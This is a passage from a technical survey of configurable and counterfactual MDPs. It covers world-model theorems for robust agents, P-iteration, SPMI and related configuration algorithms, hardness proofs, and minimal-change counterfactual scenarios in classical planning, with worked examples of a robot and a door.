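The same distinction applies to the dynamics. An agent can learn that its transition function is Pθ, or somebody can make it Pθ. The transition function is the same in both cases, but the agent may need different beliefs about everything else.

Suppose a caretaker is in on one day in three, and the door is unlocked on 80 percent of those days and 5 percent of the others, or 30 percent of days overall. If the robot learns that the door is unlocked, the probability that the caretaker is in rises from one third to 0.267/0.3, or about 89 percent. If somebody removes the lock instead, that probability stays at one third.

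Whether the robot learns that the door is unlocked or somebody removes the lock can affect how well it expects to do. Suppose that whenever the caretaker is in, they carry the robot to the office before work, so it starts at its goal and gets 0. Otherwise it starts at the charging station, from which an unlocked door gives it −1. On learning that the door is unlocked, the robot should expect about −0.11, mostly because it probably started at its goal. If somebody removes the lock, it should expect −0.67.

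In the definition of a Counterfactual MDP, J(θ) uses the same starting probabilities μ₀ for every configuration. This is correct if someone sets θ and the door does not affect where the robot starts. A planner that used the starting probabilities from days with an unlocked door would attribute the benefit of the caretaker's help to the unlocked door, and so overestimate the value of removing the lock.

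Making the door open may still change other things, but only things that depend on the door. If an open door attracted more people to the corridor who got in the robot's way, Pθ would have to include the crowding. A good causal model separates such effects from facts that merely tend to accompany an open door.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The discussion so far has assumed that the causal model is given. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that performs well enough under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

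In this setting, an agent makes a single decision, possibly after observing some variables. Its utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is, depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable without reference to any other variable, for example by fixing it at some value or shifting it by a constant. Two interventions can also be mixed by carrying out one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and chooses a policy for it. Its regret, δ, is the most by which its expected utility ever falls short of the best possible.

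Two assumptions restrict the decision problem. First, the decision must not influence any environmental variable that affects utility. For example, a program that labels a photograph does not change the photograph. Second, the best policy must depend on the probabilities in the environment. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could follow it without knowing anything about the environment.

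Under these assumptions, if the agent chooses an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal diagram and the joint probabilities of all variables that influence utility. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a cause that changes the spread of an outcome but never its average, so that no decision depends on it. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its policies still determine an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

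The proof treats the agent's choices as a measuring instrument. Suppose that a robot gets 1 for pushing an unlocked door, −1 for pushing a locked one and 0 for going round. An observer knows these utilities and can ask the robot what it would do under any intervention, but does not know the probability p that the door is unlocked when the caretaker is in. The observer proposes a mixture: with probability q somebody makes the caretaker come in, and otherwise somebody locks the door. The expected utility of pushing is then

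q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.

An optimal robot pushes if q is above 1/(2p) and goes round if it is below. The observer asks about many values of q and finds that the robot switches at 0.625, so p must be 0.8.

When the caretaker stays away, the robot prefers to go round, so the observer mixes that intervention with one that unlocks the door. The robot's choice switches at about 0.526, which means the door is unlocked with probability 0.05 when the caretaker is away. That differs from the probability of 0.8 when the caretaker is in, so the caretaker's presence influences the door. With no intervention on the caretaker, the switch comes at about 0.714, which gives an overall probability of 0.3. These three probabilities are consistent only if the caretaker is in on a third of days. The observer has now worked out the whole model from the robot's choices between pushing and going round. For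 longer chains of causes, the full proof starts with the variables closest to the utility and works backwards.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent copes with local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer changes would reveal less complete models. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions don't influence the environment, which is a serious restriction because the agent's actions change the state in most MDPs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the theorem without this second assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

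A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents do not receive a description of each intervention and have to detect changes with senses that are themselves part of the world. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so any agent that can adapt to unknown changes must also have learned a causal model. The reply is correct, but the theorem then applies to fewer agents. For example, a robot that observed nothing before choosing whether to push could not adapt to an unannounced change.

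The post also objects to the phrase "world model", because the theorem shows only that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's choices, not that the agent contains or consults one. The observer chooses the variables, so somebody who asked the same agent about a different set would get a different model. The post compares this with the theorem that one can assign a utility function to anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms, which does not imply that people calculate utilities. The objection does not affect Richens and Everitt's claim that the policy and the model contain equivalent information, but the stronger claim that the agent reasons with the model would need separate evidence.

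### Many goals instead of many environments

The follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

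If this holds for all goals up to depth n, one can work out every transition probability P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal and at most 0.092 if it achieves only half the best possible success rate. Greater depth compensates for a high failure rate. But for rare transitions, the error can be large compared with the probability itself, and an imperfect agent may not have learned them.

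The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a sticking door opens on 30 percent of pushes, independently each time. The observer has the agent choose between committing to at most r successes in its next ten pushes and committing to more than r. The agent's first action shows which commitment it has chosen. The chance of at most two successes is 38 percent and the chance of at most three is 65 percent, so an optimal agent switches from "more" to "at most" when r reaches 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is around 0.3, and more pushes give a finer estimate.

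An agent that cares only about the next step does not have to learn the transition probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to lead immediately to a given state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy may give no information about these probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumption. In random environments with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. But the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

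The recovered transition function predicts the effects of setting actions, but not always the effects of replacing mechanisms. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose the state records whether the caretaker is in and whether the door is unlocked. To pursue goals, an agent needs only the probabilities of tomorrow's state given today's state and its action. Those probabilities may be the same whether the caretaker unlocks the door or an unlocked door makes somebody call the caretaker. Removing the lock would bring the caretaker in only in the second case. An agent could therefore be optimal for every goal in its present world and still not know what would happen if that world's mechanisms changed.

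Later papers have questioned the theorem's assumptions and extended the result. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent is uniformly good. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its action depends only on the goal and the present state, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is compatible with the original theorem, which assumes a fixed maximum depth and allows agents with a memory. But it counts against the idea that ever deeper goals could yield an arbitrarily accurate model from a mediocre agent. They propose checking transitions one at a time, so that an agent can pass for the steps its plans depend on and fail elsewhere. Their procedure compares its result with the true probability, so it suits an auditor who already knows the environment.

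*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, with a failure rate below one half, and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average regret. Nayebi warns that when part of the state is hidden, different dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance does not in general reveal the true transition function. Good performance does require a memory that distinguishes histories with different prospects.

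None of these results shows that an agent plans with the model that an observer can extract from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this about their own theorem. Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model.

Nayebi also notes that the recovered transition function describes the effects of interventions only if choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, with no hidden common cause of the action and its result. Even a perfect transition function does not determine how a past episode would have gone under a different action. Suppose a caretaker tosses a coin each morning to choose which of a building's two doors to unlock, left or right. In another building, the caretaker tosses a coin to choose whether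 to unlock both doors or neither. A robot that tries one door a day succeeds half the time with either door in either building, so the two transition functions are the same. But if the robot tried the left door and failed, the right door would have opened in the first building and not in the second. Unless every action has only one possible result, telling such cases apart requires knowing the equations and the noise that produce the probabilities.

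## Finding a better world: algorithms, hardness and experiments

If there are only a few possible configurations, a planner can solve the MDP for each one, subtract the cost and keep the best. But ten doors that are either open or shut give 1,024 configurations, and doors that can be partly open give infinitely many. In 2018, Silva and colleagues therefore proposed P-iteration, which starts from some configuration and repeatedly moves to a slightly better one nearby.

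### P-iteration

One run goes as follows.

1. Pick a random configuration θ.
2. Solve the MDP for θ with an ordinary planning method. This gives an optimal policy π and the value V(s) of every state.
3. Hold π fixed and work out how its value would respond to a small change in each part of θ. Subtract the corresponding change in cost. The result is the gradient ∇F(θ), which points in the direction in which F rises fastest.
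4. Replace θ with θ + α∇F(θ), where α sets the size of the step. If this point lies outside Θ, use the nearest point inside. For example, a step that would open a door to 1.2 opens it to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until θ hardly changes, and record F(θ).

The planner does this from many random starting points and returns the best configuration it finds. The original configuration θ₀ counts as a candidate, so it never recommends a change that is worse than leaving the world unchanged.

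Step 3 needs a formula. Let M be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows π under Pθ, and let r be the list of rewards it gets in each state. The Bellman equation is then V = r + γMV. Differentiating both sides with π fixed gives ∇V = γ(∇M)V + γM∇V, and solving for ∇V gives

∇V = γ (I − γM)⁻¹ (∇M) V,

where I is the identity matrix. Averaging over the starting probabilities μ₀ gives ∇J. The inverse matrix counts the agent's expected visits to each state, with later visits discounted. ∇M describes how a change in θ redirects the agent's moves, and V gives the value of the places to which it redirects them.

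For a single door, the formula reduces to γ times the expected discounted number of pushes, times the difference in value between the far side and the near side. In the four-square corridor with θ at 0.5, pushing is worth −1.82 and the office is worth 0, so the difference is 1.82. The robot also makes 1.82 discounted pushes on average, so the slope is 0.9 × 1.82 × 1.82, or about 2.98. Raising θ by 0.01 would therefore gain the robot about 0.03.

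Although the best policy also depends on θ, holding the policy fixed gives the exact slope of J(θ) wherever the current policy remains optimal for all nearby transition functions. Silva and colleagues showed this in 2019; the 2018 paper had presented the method as an approximation. Where the condition holds, J(θ) and the value of the fixed policy are the same function throughout the neighbourhood, so they have the same slope. The condition usually holds, because the value of every policy changes continuously with the transition probabilities, so a policy that is strictly better than its rivals stays better after a small enough change.

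The exceptions are configurations where two policies tie. In the corridor, pushing and going round tie at a θ of about 0.3, where the slope jumps from 0 to 6.6 and J has no derivative. Such points make up a vanishingly small part of the configuration space. A climb would not end at one, because J is the highest of several curves and its slope can only increase where one curve overtakes another.

Silva and colleagues also derived the gradient without fixing the policy, by differentiating the optimisation problem that defines V∗. This gives the same gradient but requires solving a larger system of equations. With 40 states and five actions, the system has 240 equations instead of 40.

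### Flat regions

When θ is below about 0.3, the corridor robot ignores the door, so its expected number of pushes is zero. The gradient is therefore also zero, and a search that starts there stops immediately. The same happens whenever the optimal policy avoids the part of the world that θ would change.

This is a serious limitation, because the actual world often lies in a flat region. A search that started only from the shut door would find no benefit in opening it.

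Random restarts avoid the problem by starting in worlds where the door is already partly open. If θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about seven in ten starts land on the slope. Restarts are less reliable with many doors, because a start that opens every door partway can lead to a configuration that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Such local maxima become more common as the number of parameters grows.

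### The 2018 tests

Silva and colleagues tested P-iteration on corridors two squares wide, on square mazes and on the taxi problem, a standard test in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger and drops them at one of four sites. Some of the walls were doors that could open by any amount. The cost of opening a door by more than a few hundredths was nearly constant, at 1 divided by the number of states. The agent was equally likely to start in any state. Each run used 50 random restarts, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

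| Task | Doors | Value before any change | Value after the change, minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 2 × 10 | 1 | −5.61 | −3.86 |
| Corridor, 2 × 10 | 5 | −5.61 | −3.90 |
| Corridor, 2 × 50 | 1 | −9.00 | −8.12 |
| Corridor, 2 × 50 | 25 | −9.00 | −8.23 |
| Maze, 6 × 6 | 5 | −7.28 | −3.98 |
| Maze, 15 × 15 | 14 | −9.56 | −7.24 |
| Taxi | 1 | 80.13 | 82.66 |
| Taxi | 5 | 80.13 | 89.88 |

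P-iteration found an improvement in every case, but in the corridors the results got slightly worse as the number of doors increased. Extra doors cannot lower the best achievable value, because the planner can leave them shut. In the 2 × 10 corridor, opening only the door next to the goal gives exactly −3.86. If that door was among the five, the average of −3.90 falls short of the best by at least 0.04, a little less than the fee for one unnecessary door. The flat fee may have contributed. Once a door is well open, closing it a little hardly reduces the fee, so the gradient towards shutting a door the robot does not need is close to zero.

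They also generated random MDPs with 5 to 20 states, 2 to 4 actions and up to 15 adjustable parameters. P-iteration raised the value in these MDPs too, but the gain shrank as the number of states and actions grew.

The last test concerned a robot that had learned to pour water into a cup at one position. Attempting to pour had a cost of 1, failing added 9, and declining to try had a cost of 5. Without discounting, pouring is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 5/9. Silva and colleagues recorded six pouring movements on a real robot and used them to estimate how the chance of success falls as the cup moves away from the trained position. They then ran P-iteration on this model from 12 starting positions of the cup.

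Before any change, the average value was −4.57, not much better than always declining. The cost of moving the cup was a weight β times the distance. With β at 0, the average rose to −1, which means certain success. It rose to −2.55 with β at 5 and to −3.73 with β at 10. These averages exclude the cost of moving the cup, so the net gains at the two higher weights were smaller than these increases.

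All of these problems are small, and the main comparison was with the unchanged world. The tests show that gradient search can find useful changes, but not that it works better or faster than another search method.

### Why the general problem is hard

Silva and colleagues proved in 2019 that choosing the best configuration is NP-hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a formula of a certain form. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three things to hold. Their example has two clauses and four variables:

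(x₁ or not x₂ or x₄) and (not x₁ or not x₃ or x₄).

They turn the formula into an MDP. Each clause becomes a chain with a starting state followed by three states, one for each part of the clause. At each of those three states, the agent either escapes to a goal or moves on. If it fails to escape from the last one, it ends in a failure state with a reward of −1. All other rewards are 0. The agent is equally likely to start in either chain. It has only one action, so it has nothing to decide.

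What remains is the choice of the escape probabilities, and the proof ties these together. At a state for x₁ the agent escapes with probability ε₁, and at a state for "not x₁" with probability 1 − ε₁. The other variables work in the same way. The agent's chance of failing is therefore

(1 − ε₁) ε₂ (1 − ε₄) in the first chain, and ε₁ ε₃ (1 − ε₄) in the second.

The value of the configuration is 0 only if both products are zero, so each product must contain a factor of exactly zero. A factor is zero when the corresponding part of the clause is true. For example, setting ε₁ and ε₂ to 1 and ε₃ and ε₄ to 0 makes both products zero, and the matching assignment, with x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ and x₄ false, satisfies the formula. Setting an ε between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because it never makes a factor zero. A method that could always determine whether the best configuration has a value of 0 could therefore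 determine whether any such formula has a solution.

The problem is hard because states share parameters. Raising ε₁ helps in the first chain but hurts in the second. If each state had its own escape probability, setting them all to 1 would solve the problem. Optimistic planning in a bounded-parameter MDP can be efficient because states there don't share parameters. The proof doesn't depend on costs, since changing the world is free in this construction.

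The paper concludes that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can solve every instance. The proof shows only that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, in which case 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP would also have polynomial-time algorithms.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. For example, in a corridor where opening doors carries no penalty, the parameters do not conflict, because a robot can ignore an open door it doesn't need. The best configuration is to open every door.

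### Doors and car set-ups

How hard a particular problem is to state and to solve depends partly on how θ determines the transition function. Silva and colleagues distinguish between local and global parameterisations. A local parameterisation adjusts particular transition probabilities. The corridor door is an example, with one number that says how often a push succeeds. A global parameterisation starts from a list of complete worlds P₁, P₂ and so on, and mixes them:

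Pθ = θ₁P₁ + θ₂P₂ + …,

where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The local form suits doors because ten doors can be described with ten numbers, whereas a global parameterisation would have to list all 1,024 combinations of open and shut doors. For car set-ups, the global form works better. In a racing problem that Metelli and colleagues introduced, an engine boost allows higher speeds but makes breakdowns more likely, so it affects every state in which the car is going fast. Describing the car once with the boost and once without it is easier than adjusting all those probabilities one by one. The problem has two settings with two options each, which makes four complete worlds, and each further two-way setting would double that number.

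Giving two worlds equal weight in a mixture also means assuming that on each step the car behaves like one or the other with equal probability. A real car with its wing halfway between two positions may behave differently from both. The mixture is accurate by definition for a door that lets the robot through on some fraction of pushes.

Both forms restrict the values that θ can take, so P-iteration has to bring any step that leaves Θ back into it. A softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1, avoids this. But the probabilities can then approach 0 and 1 without ever reaching them, so a door can never be completely open.

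### Safe Policy-Model Iteration

P-iteration evaluates worlds in a computer, so passing through bad ones does no harm. But when a factory adjusts its machines while they are running, a bad setting can do harm. Metelli and colleagues designed Safe Policy-Model Iteration (SPMI) so that performance never falls from one step to the next.

At each step, SPMI has a current policy π and transition function P. It picks a target for each, π̄ and P̄, and moves part of the way:

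π′ = απ̄ + (1 − α)π and P′ = βP̄ + (1 − β)P,

with α and β between 0 and 1. To choose them, it uses a lower bound on the improvement:

J(P′, π′) − J(P, π) ≥ (Aπ + Aₚ)/(1 − γ) − γ ΔQ D / (2(1 − γ)²).

Aπ is the average gain from choosing a single action by the new policy and then carrying on as before. Aₚ is the average gain from letting the new transition function determine a single next state. Both averages are over the states that the agent currently visits. After the change it will visit other states, where the new policy or dynamics might do worse, and the last term allows for this. ΔQ is the largest difference in expected return between any two state-action pairs. D measures how far the new policy and transition function are from the old ones.

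The gains grow in proportion to the step size and D grows with its square, so a small enough step towards a target with a positive gain is sure to be an improvement. Moving the policy and the transition function together adds extra terms to D, because each change makes the estimate for the other less reliable. As a result, the bound is always highest at one of four kinds of step: moving only the policy, moving only the transition function, moving the policy partway and the transition function all the way to its target, or moving the transition function partway and the policy all the way. SPMI calculates the best step of each kind and takes the one with the highest guaranteed improvement.

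Metelli and colleagues tested SPMI on a model of a student and a teacher. The teacher makes statements such as "A + C = 3", and the student assigns numbers to the letters and earns a reward of 1 whenever the assignment satisfies the statement. The student can change the assignment only by a limited amount at a time. Configuring the environment means choosing which statements the teacher makes. The teacher can therefore raise the reward by making only statements the student can already satisfy, so the model is more useful for testing the algorithm than for representing teaching.

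In the smallest version, with 12 states and four actions, SPMI took 16,234 steps to converge. Alternating between the policy and the teacher took 30,923 steps, finishing the policy before starting on the teacher took 22,130, and finishing the teacher first took 7,705. Across eight versions of the problem, SPMI was fastest or joint fastest in four and second in two, and it always converged within 20,345 steps. The fixed orders were less dependable. Starting with the teacher was fastest in three versions and slowest in three others, while starting with the policy failed to converge within 50,000 steps in two.

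The numbers of steps are large because the bound is conservative. These tests used a discount factor of 0.99 and had a ΔQ of 9.56. With those values, a gain of 0.5 and a distance of 1 between the current and target policies would justify moving only about 0.05 percent of the way to the target policy.

In the racing problem, a driver earns a reward of 1 for reaching the finish within 20 time steps. On one track, with 675 states, SPMI could adjust only the car's stability, and more stability at high speed meant less at low speed. It raised high-speed stability to the maximum while the driver was still learning, then later moved back to the best setting, a mixture of the two. Training the driver first and adjusting the car afterwards gave almost the same final result. On another track, SPMI could also adjust the engine boost. It settled on high-speed stability with an intermediate boost, and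 reached that configuration sooner than the alternatives did.

Because SPMI guarantees steady improvement, it can get stuck in a world that isn't the best one, as Metelli and colleagues show with a small example. An agent is heavily punished if it makes two unlucky moves in a row. In one world the moves have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and in the other 0.9 and 0.1, so the chance of punishment is 9 percent in both. In an even mixture of the two, each move has probability 0.5, and the chance rises to 25 percent. The two worlds differ slightly in their other rewards, but if SPMI starts in the worse one, it stays there, because every path to the better one leads through lower performance. P-iteration could reach the better world by a random restart.

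SPMI's shortfall from the best world is at least bounded. For a fixed policy, once no available world gives an average gain, the shortfall is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest gain that any world gives in any single state and action. With γ at 0.9, the bound is ten times that gain.

### Continuous problems and unknown dynamics

SPMI works only with finite sets of states and actions, and the configurator must know exactly how each setting affects the dynamics. Metelli's 2022 overview describes a successor, Relative Entropy Model Policy Search (REMPS), that removes both restrictions. The configurator needs to know only which settings it can change, and it learns their effects from experience. In the racing simulator TORCS, REMPS adjusted the front wing, rear wing and brake balance while learning to drive. Over ten runs, it learned faster and performed better in the end than a similar method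 that kept the car's settings fixed. It also beat a driving program supplied for comparison.

The bound behind SPMI has a weakness in continuous problems. It treats two transition functions as completely different if they never lead to the same state, even if the states they lead to place a robot only a millimetre apart. Metelli (2024), in *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes of one function would have to be moved to match those of the other, so a difference of a millimetre counts as small.

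The new bound requires the rewards, policies and dynamics to vary smoothly, and γLₚ(1 + Lπ) to be below 1, where Lₚ and Lπ limit how sharply the next state and the agent's action respond to small differences in the situation. If γ is 0.9 and Lπ is 1, Lₚ must be below about 0.56, which excludes systems in which small differences grow, such as a car on the verge of a skid. In the version that separates the effects of the policy and the configuration, the penalty also grows in proportion to the distance instead of its square. Reducing the step then shrinks the gain and the penalty at the same rate, so there may be no step that the bound can certify as safe. Metelli presents the result as a starting point for algorithms and does not build one.

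Srivastava's 2026 paper on flying relays returns to gradients, but estimates them from experience without a model of the dynamics. It uses two copies of the environment's parameters, one for the present step and the other for all later steps. At each step along the agent's path, the method estimates how much a small change in the first copy would alter the total cost, and the sum of these estimates gives the gradient. In the corridor with θ at 0.5, the slope for making a single push slightly more likely to succeed is 1.64. Multiplying this by the discounted number of pushes, 1.82, gives 2.98, as before.

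A learning program can use observed transitions to estimate the effect of changing one step, provided that the parameters vary a little while it collects those transitions. Srivastava's algorithm adds random noise to the relay positions at every hop. This is easy in a simulation, but real relays would have to be moved for each message. In simulated networks, the resulting costs were on average within about 1 percent of those from a method that knew the dynamics. They were also about 3.4 percent lower than those from a common alternative, which keeps a probability distribution over designs and shifts it towards designs that do well.

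Lu and colleagues consider worlds that also change by themselves, such as a road that deteriorates without maintenance. In each episode, an agent must decide how much of a fixed budget to spend on restoring the transition function. They approximate the value of a changed world with a straight line, using the same derivative as P-iteration. For fixed policies, this makes allocating the budget a convex problem, so it has no inferior local maxima and standard software can solve it. The approximation is accurate only for small changes. In the corridor, a straight line drawn from θ = 0.5 gives a value of −0.33 for a fully open door, while the true value is −1. Their cost function rises exponentially with the size of a change, which keeps changes small but does not suit a door that takes the same share of the budget to open a little or all the way.

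In a recent application, *EnvOpt* (2026) treats the environment of tool-using AI agents as a third thing to optimise, alongside the model's parameters and the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and task. An automated pipeline proposes changes to the environment and rejects those that do not help. On five benchmarks, it significantly reduced the cost of running the agents while maintaining or raising their success rates, and it did much better than changing the tools alone. The improvements carried over to other models and harnesses. The savings were more than ten times the cost of running the pipeline. The C(θ) of a Counterfactual MDP leaves out this expense, since it covers the effort of changing the world but not the effort of finding out which change to make.

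## The smallest change that makes a plan possible

Classical planning leaves out the probabilities and rewards of an MDP. A classical planning problem has a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state that specifies which facts hold at the start, and a goal. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and effects, which make certain facts true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the initial state and that ends with the goal satisfied.

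When a planning problem has no plan, one can ask what smallest change would make a plan possible. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) turns this question into a general definition. In its main example, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck, the meat and the coffee are at a depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop. One-way roads connect the three places, and nobody can walk along them, so the driver cannot get to the truck. If the driver started at the depot, the driver could load both goods, drive to the butcher, unload the meat, drive on to the coffee shop and unload the coffee.

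### Measuring the distance to another problem

The definition starts from a possible-change relation, which lists the pairs of planning problems that are one permitted change apart. The distance from the original problem to another is the smallest number of permitted changes needed to reach it. The user also specifies a property that plans should have. The property can be a condition on the whole sequence of states, such as "the truck does not reach the butcher until it has been to the coffee shop".

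An existential counterfactual scenario is a problem, at the smallest possible distance from the original, in which at least one plan has the property. A universal counterfactual scenario is a problem, at the smallest possible distance from the original, in which at least one plan exists and every plan has the property. Without the requirement that a plan exists, making the goal impossible would satisfy any demand on all plans.

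Gigante and colleagues study three kinds of change. The first flips a single fact in the initial state. The second changes whether a given state counts as reaching the goal. The third changes whether an agent can take a particular action in a given state. The paper leaves out changes to the effects of actions, partly because these make it too easy to cheat, for example by letting the first action achieve the goal directly.

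Moving the driver to the depot takes two flips, because "driver at the coffee shop" has to become false and "driver at the depot" true. The second flip alone would make a plan possible, but it would put the driver in two places at once. Gigante and colleagues therefore let the user add plausibility constraints. If everything must be in exactly one place, the distance is 2. There can be several smallest changes. For example, moving the truck to the coffee shop also takes two flips, and it works equally well if a road leads from there to the depot.

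Changes to the goal need constraints even more. An existential scenario that changes the goal has a distance of at most 1, because one can take any sequence of actions with the wanted property and declare its final state a goal. For example, the stranded driver's problem becomes solvable if staying at the coffee shop counts as success.

A universal example shows how the measure can depart from common sense, because the change that is easiest to describe is far from the smallest. Suppose the driver starts at the depot and the user wants every plan to end with the truck back there. Gigante and colleagues suggest adding "truck at the depot" to the goal. If the model has 20 facts (twelve for where the driver, truck and goods are, two for goods in the truck and six for roads), the original goal fixes two of them and leaves 262,144 states. The addition removes half of these, so its distance is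 131,072. But most of the removed states could never occur. Once both deliveries are complete, the truck and driver must be together at one of the three places, so removing only the two states in which they are away from the depot rules out the same plans, at a distance of 2.

### How hard the smallest change is to find

Deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve every problem in this class using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, though possibly in exponential time. Gigante and colleagues ask how much harder it is to decide whether a suitable scenario exists within a given number of changes.

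| What may change | At least one plan must have the property | Every plan must have the property |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Action preconditions | PSPACE-complete | In NEXP^NP, exact difficulty unknown |

These problems are all at least as hard as planning, because with a budget of zero changes and no special property, each amounts to deciding whether a plan exists. When the changes are to the initial state, they are also no harder than planning in terms of memory, because an algorithm can try every initial state within the budget in turn and reuse the same memory each time.

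Gigante and colleagues conclude that finding a scenario is often no harder than finding a plan. This is true of the complexity class, but the running times can be very different. With 20 facts, there are 211 initial states within two flips of the original and 616,666 within ten, and the procedure may have to check them all. The paper leaves efficient algorithms to future work.

The exception in the table is the case where the preconditions may change and every plan must have the property. Its upper limit is NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it could guess correctly and get instant answers to questions in NP. Nobody has shown that the problem is that hard.

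Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, find a lower complexity for a related problem. Each change in their version adds or removes one fact in an action's preconditions or effects, so the number of useful changes is at most three times the number of actions times the number of facts. Forcing every plan to have a property is then PSPACE-complete. If the user only supplies a list of plans and wants at least one to work, the problem is NP-complete. These results do not settle the open case, because the permitted changes are different and the properties concern sequences of actions, not states.

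### What planners have changed so far

In their survey, Pozanco and colleagues sort earlier work by the part of the planning problem that changes. Their own example is a truck that has to deliver two packages through a road network.

| What changes | What researchers have used it for | Example with the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and facts | Letting plans create or remove objects | A second truck would save trips back and forth |
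| Actions | Making a task solvable, making a given plan optimal, or restricting what an agent can do | A new road leads straight to a destination |
| Initial state | Explaining why there is no plan, or spotting chances for a better one | An isolated truck gains a connection to the network |
| Goals | Adapting to surprises, or weighing goals against their costs | A truck low on fuel leaves both packages partway |

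As mentioned earlier, nobody in classical planning has changed actions to reduce plan cost (second row). Researchers have modified or removed existing actions but have not invented new ones. Few systems combine even two kinds of change, so a planner generally cannot compare building a road with settling for a nearer destination.

The size of the gap depends partly on how one models the problem. A road can be an action, as in the table, or a fact in the initial state, as in the food delivery problem. When it is a fact, existing work comes close to filling the gap. The survey describes a method by Borrajo and Veloso that identifies facts that, if changed, would allow better plans. The planner monitors those facts while the agent acts, and replans if one changes. For the robot in the corridor, such a method could identify the door as worth monitoring, but it would not evaluate whether to ask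 someone to open it.

### Least change and best value

A counterfactual scenario is the smallest change that meets a condition, while a Counterfactual MDP maximises value minus a penalty for the change, so the two criteria can lead to different worlds.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a package from a storeroom it cannot enter. Somebody could unlock a side gate, which changes one fact and gives the robot a 12-step route, or draw back two bolts on the main door, which changes two facts and gives it a 3-step route. The robot gains 20 for fetching the package and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting. It gets 0 if it stays where it is. Let c be the penalty for changing one fact.

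| Change | Facts changed | Value of the best plan | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlock the gate | 1 | 8 | 8 − c |
| Draw back the bolts | 2 | 17 | 17 − 2c |

If the only condition is that some plan fetches the package, the least change is to unlock the gate. But unlocking the gate never has the highest net value, because it beats drawing back the bolts only if c is above 9 and beats changing nothing only if c is below 8. Drawing back the bolts is best if c is below 8.5, and changing nothing is best if c is above 8.5. The least-change criterion therefore selects a poor route when c is low and a change that is not worth making when c is high.

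A stricter condition can remove the disagreement. If the robot must fetch the package within five steps, the smallest change is to draw back the bolts. A world with the highest net value also requires the smallest change of any world with at least as much value, because a smaller change that achieved as much would have a higher net value. A suitable threshold on value would therefore always lead to that world, but finding the threshold requires the same information as maximising net value.

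An advantage of the least-change criterion is that costs and rewards don't have to be expressed in the same unit. It also suits explanation, because when a planner reports that no plan exists, the user mainly wants to know what prevents one. However, the number of changes can be a poor guide to effort. In the food delivery problem, building a road changes only one fact but takes more effort than moving the driver, which changes two. Lewis's theory of counterfactual conditionals also uses the closest worlds, but it defines closeness as overall similarity.

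### Changing the plan and leaving the world alone

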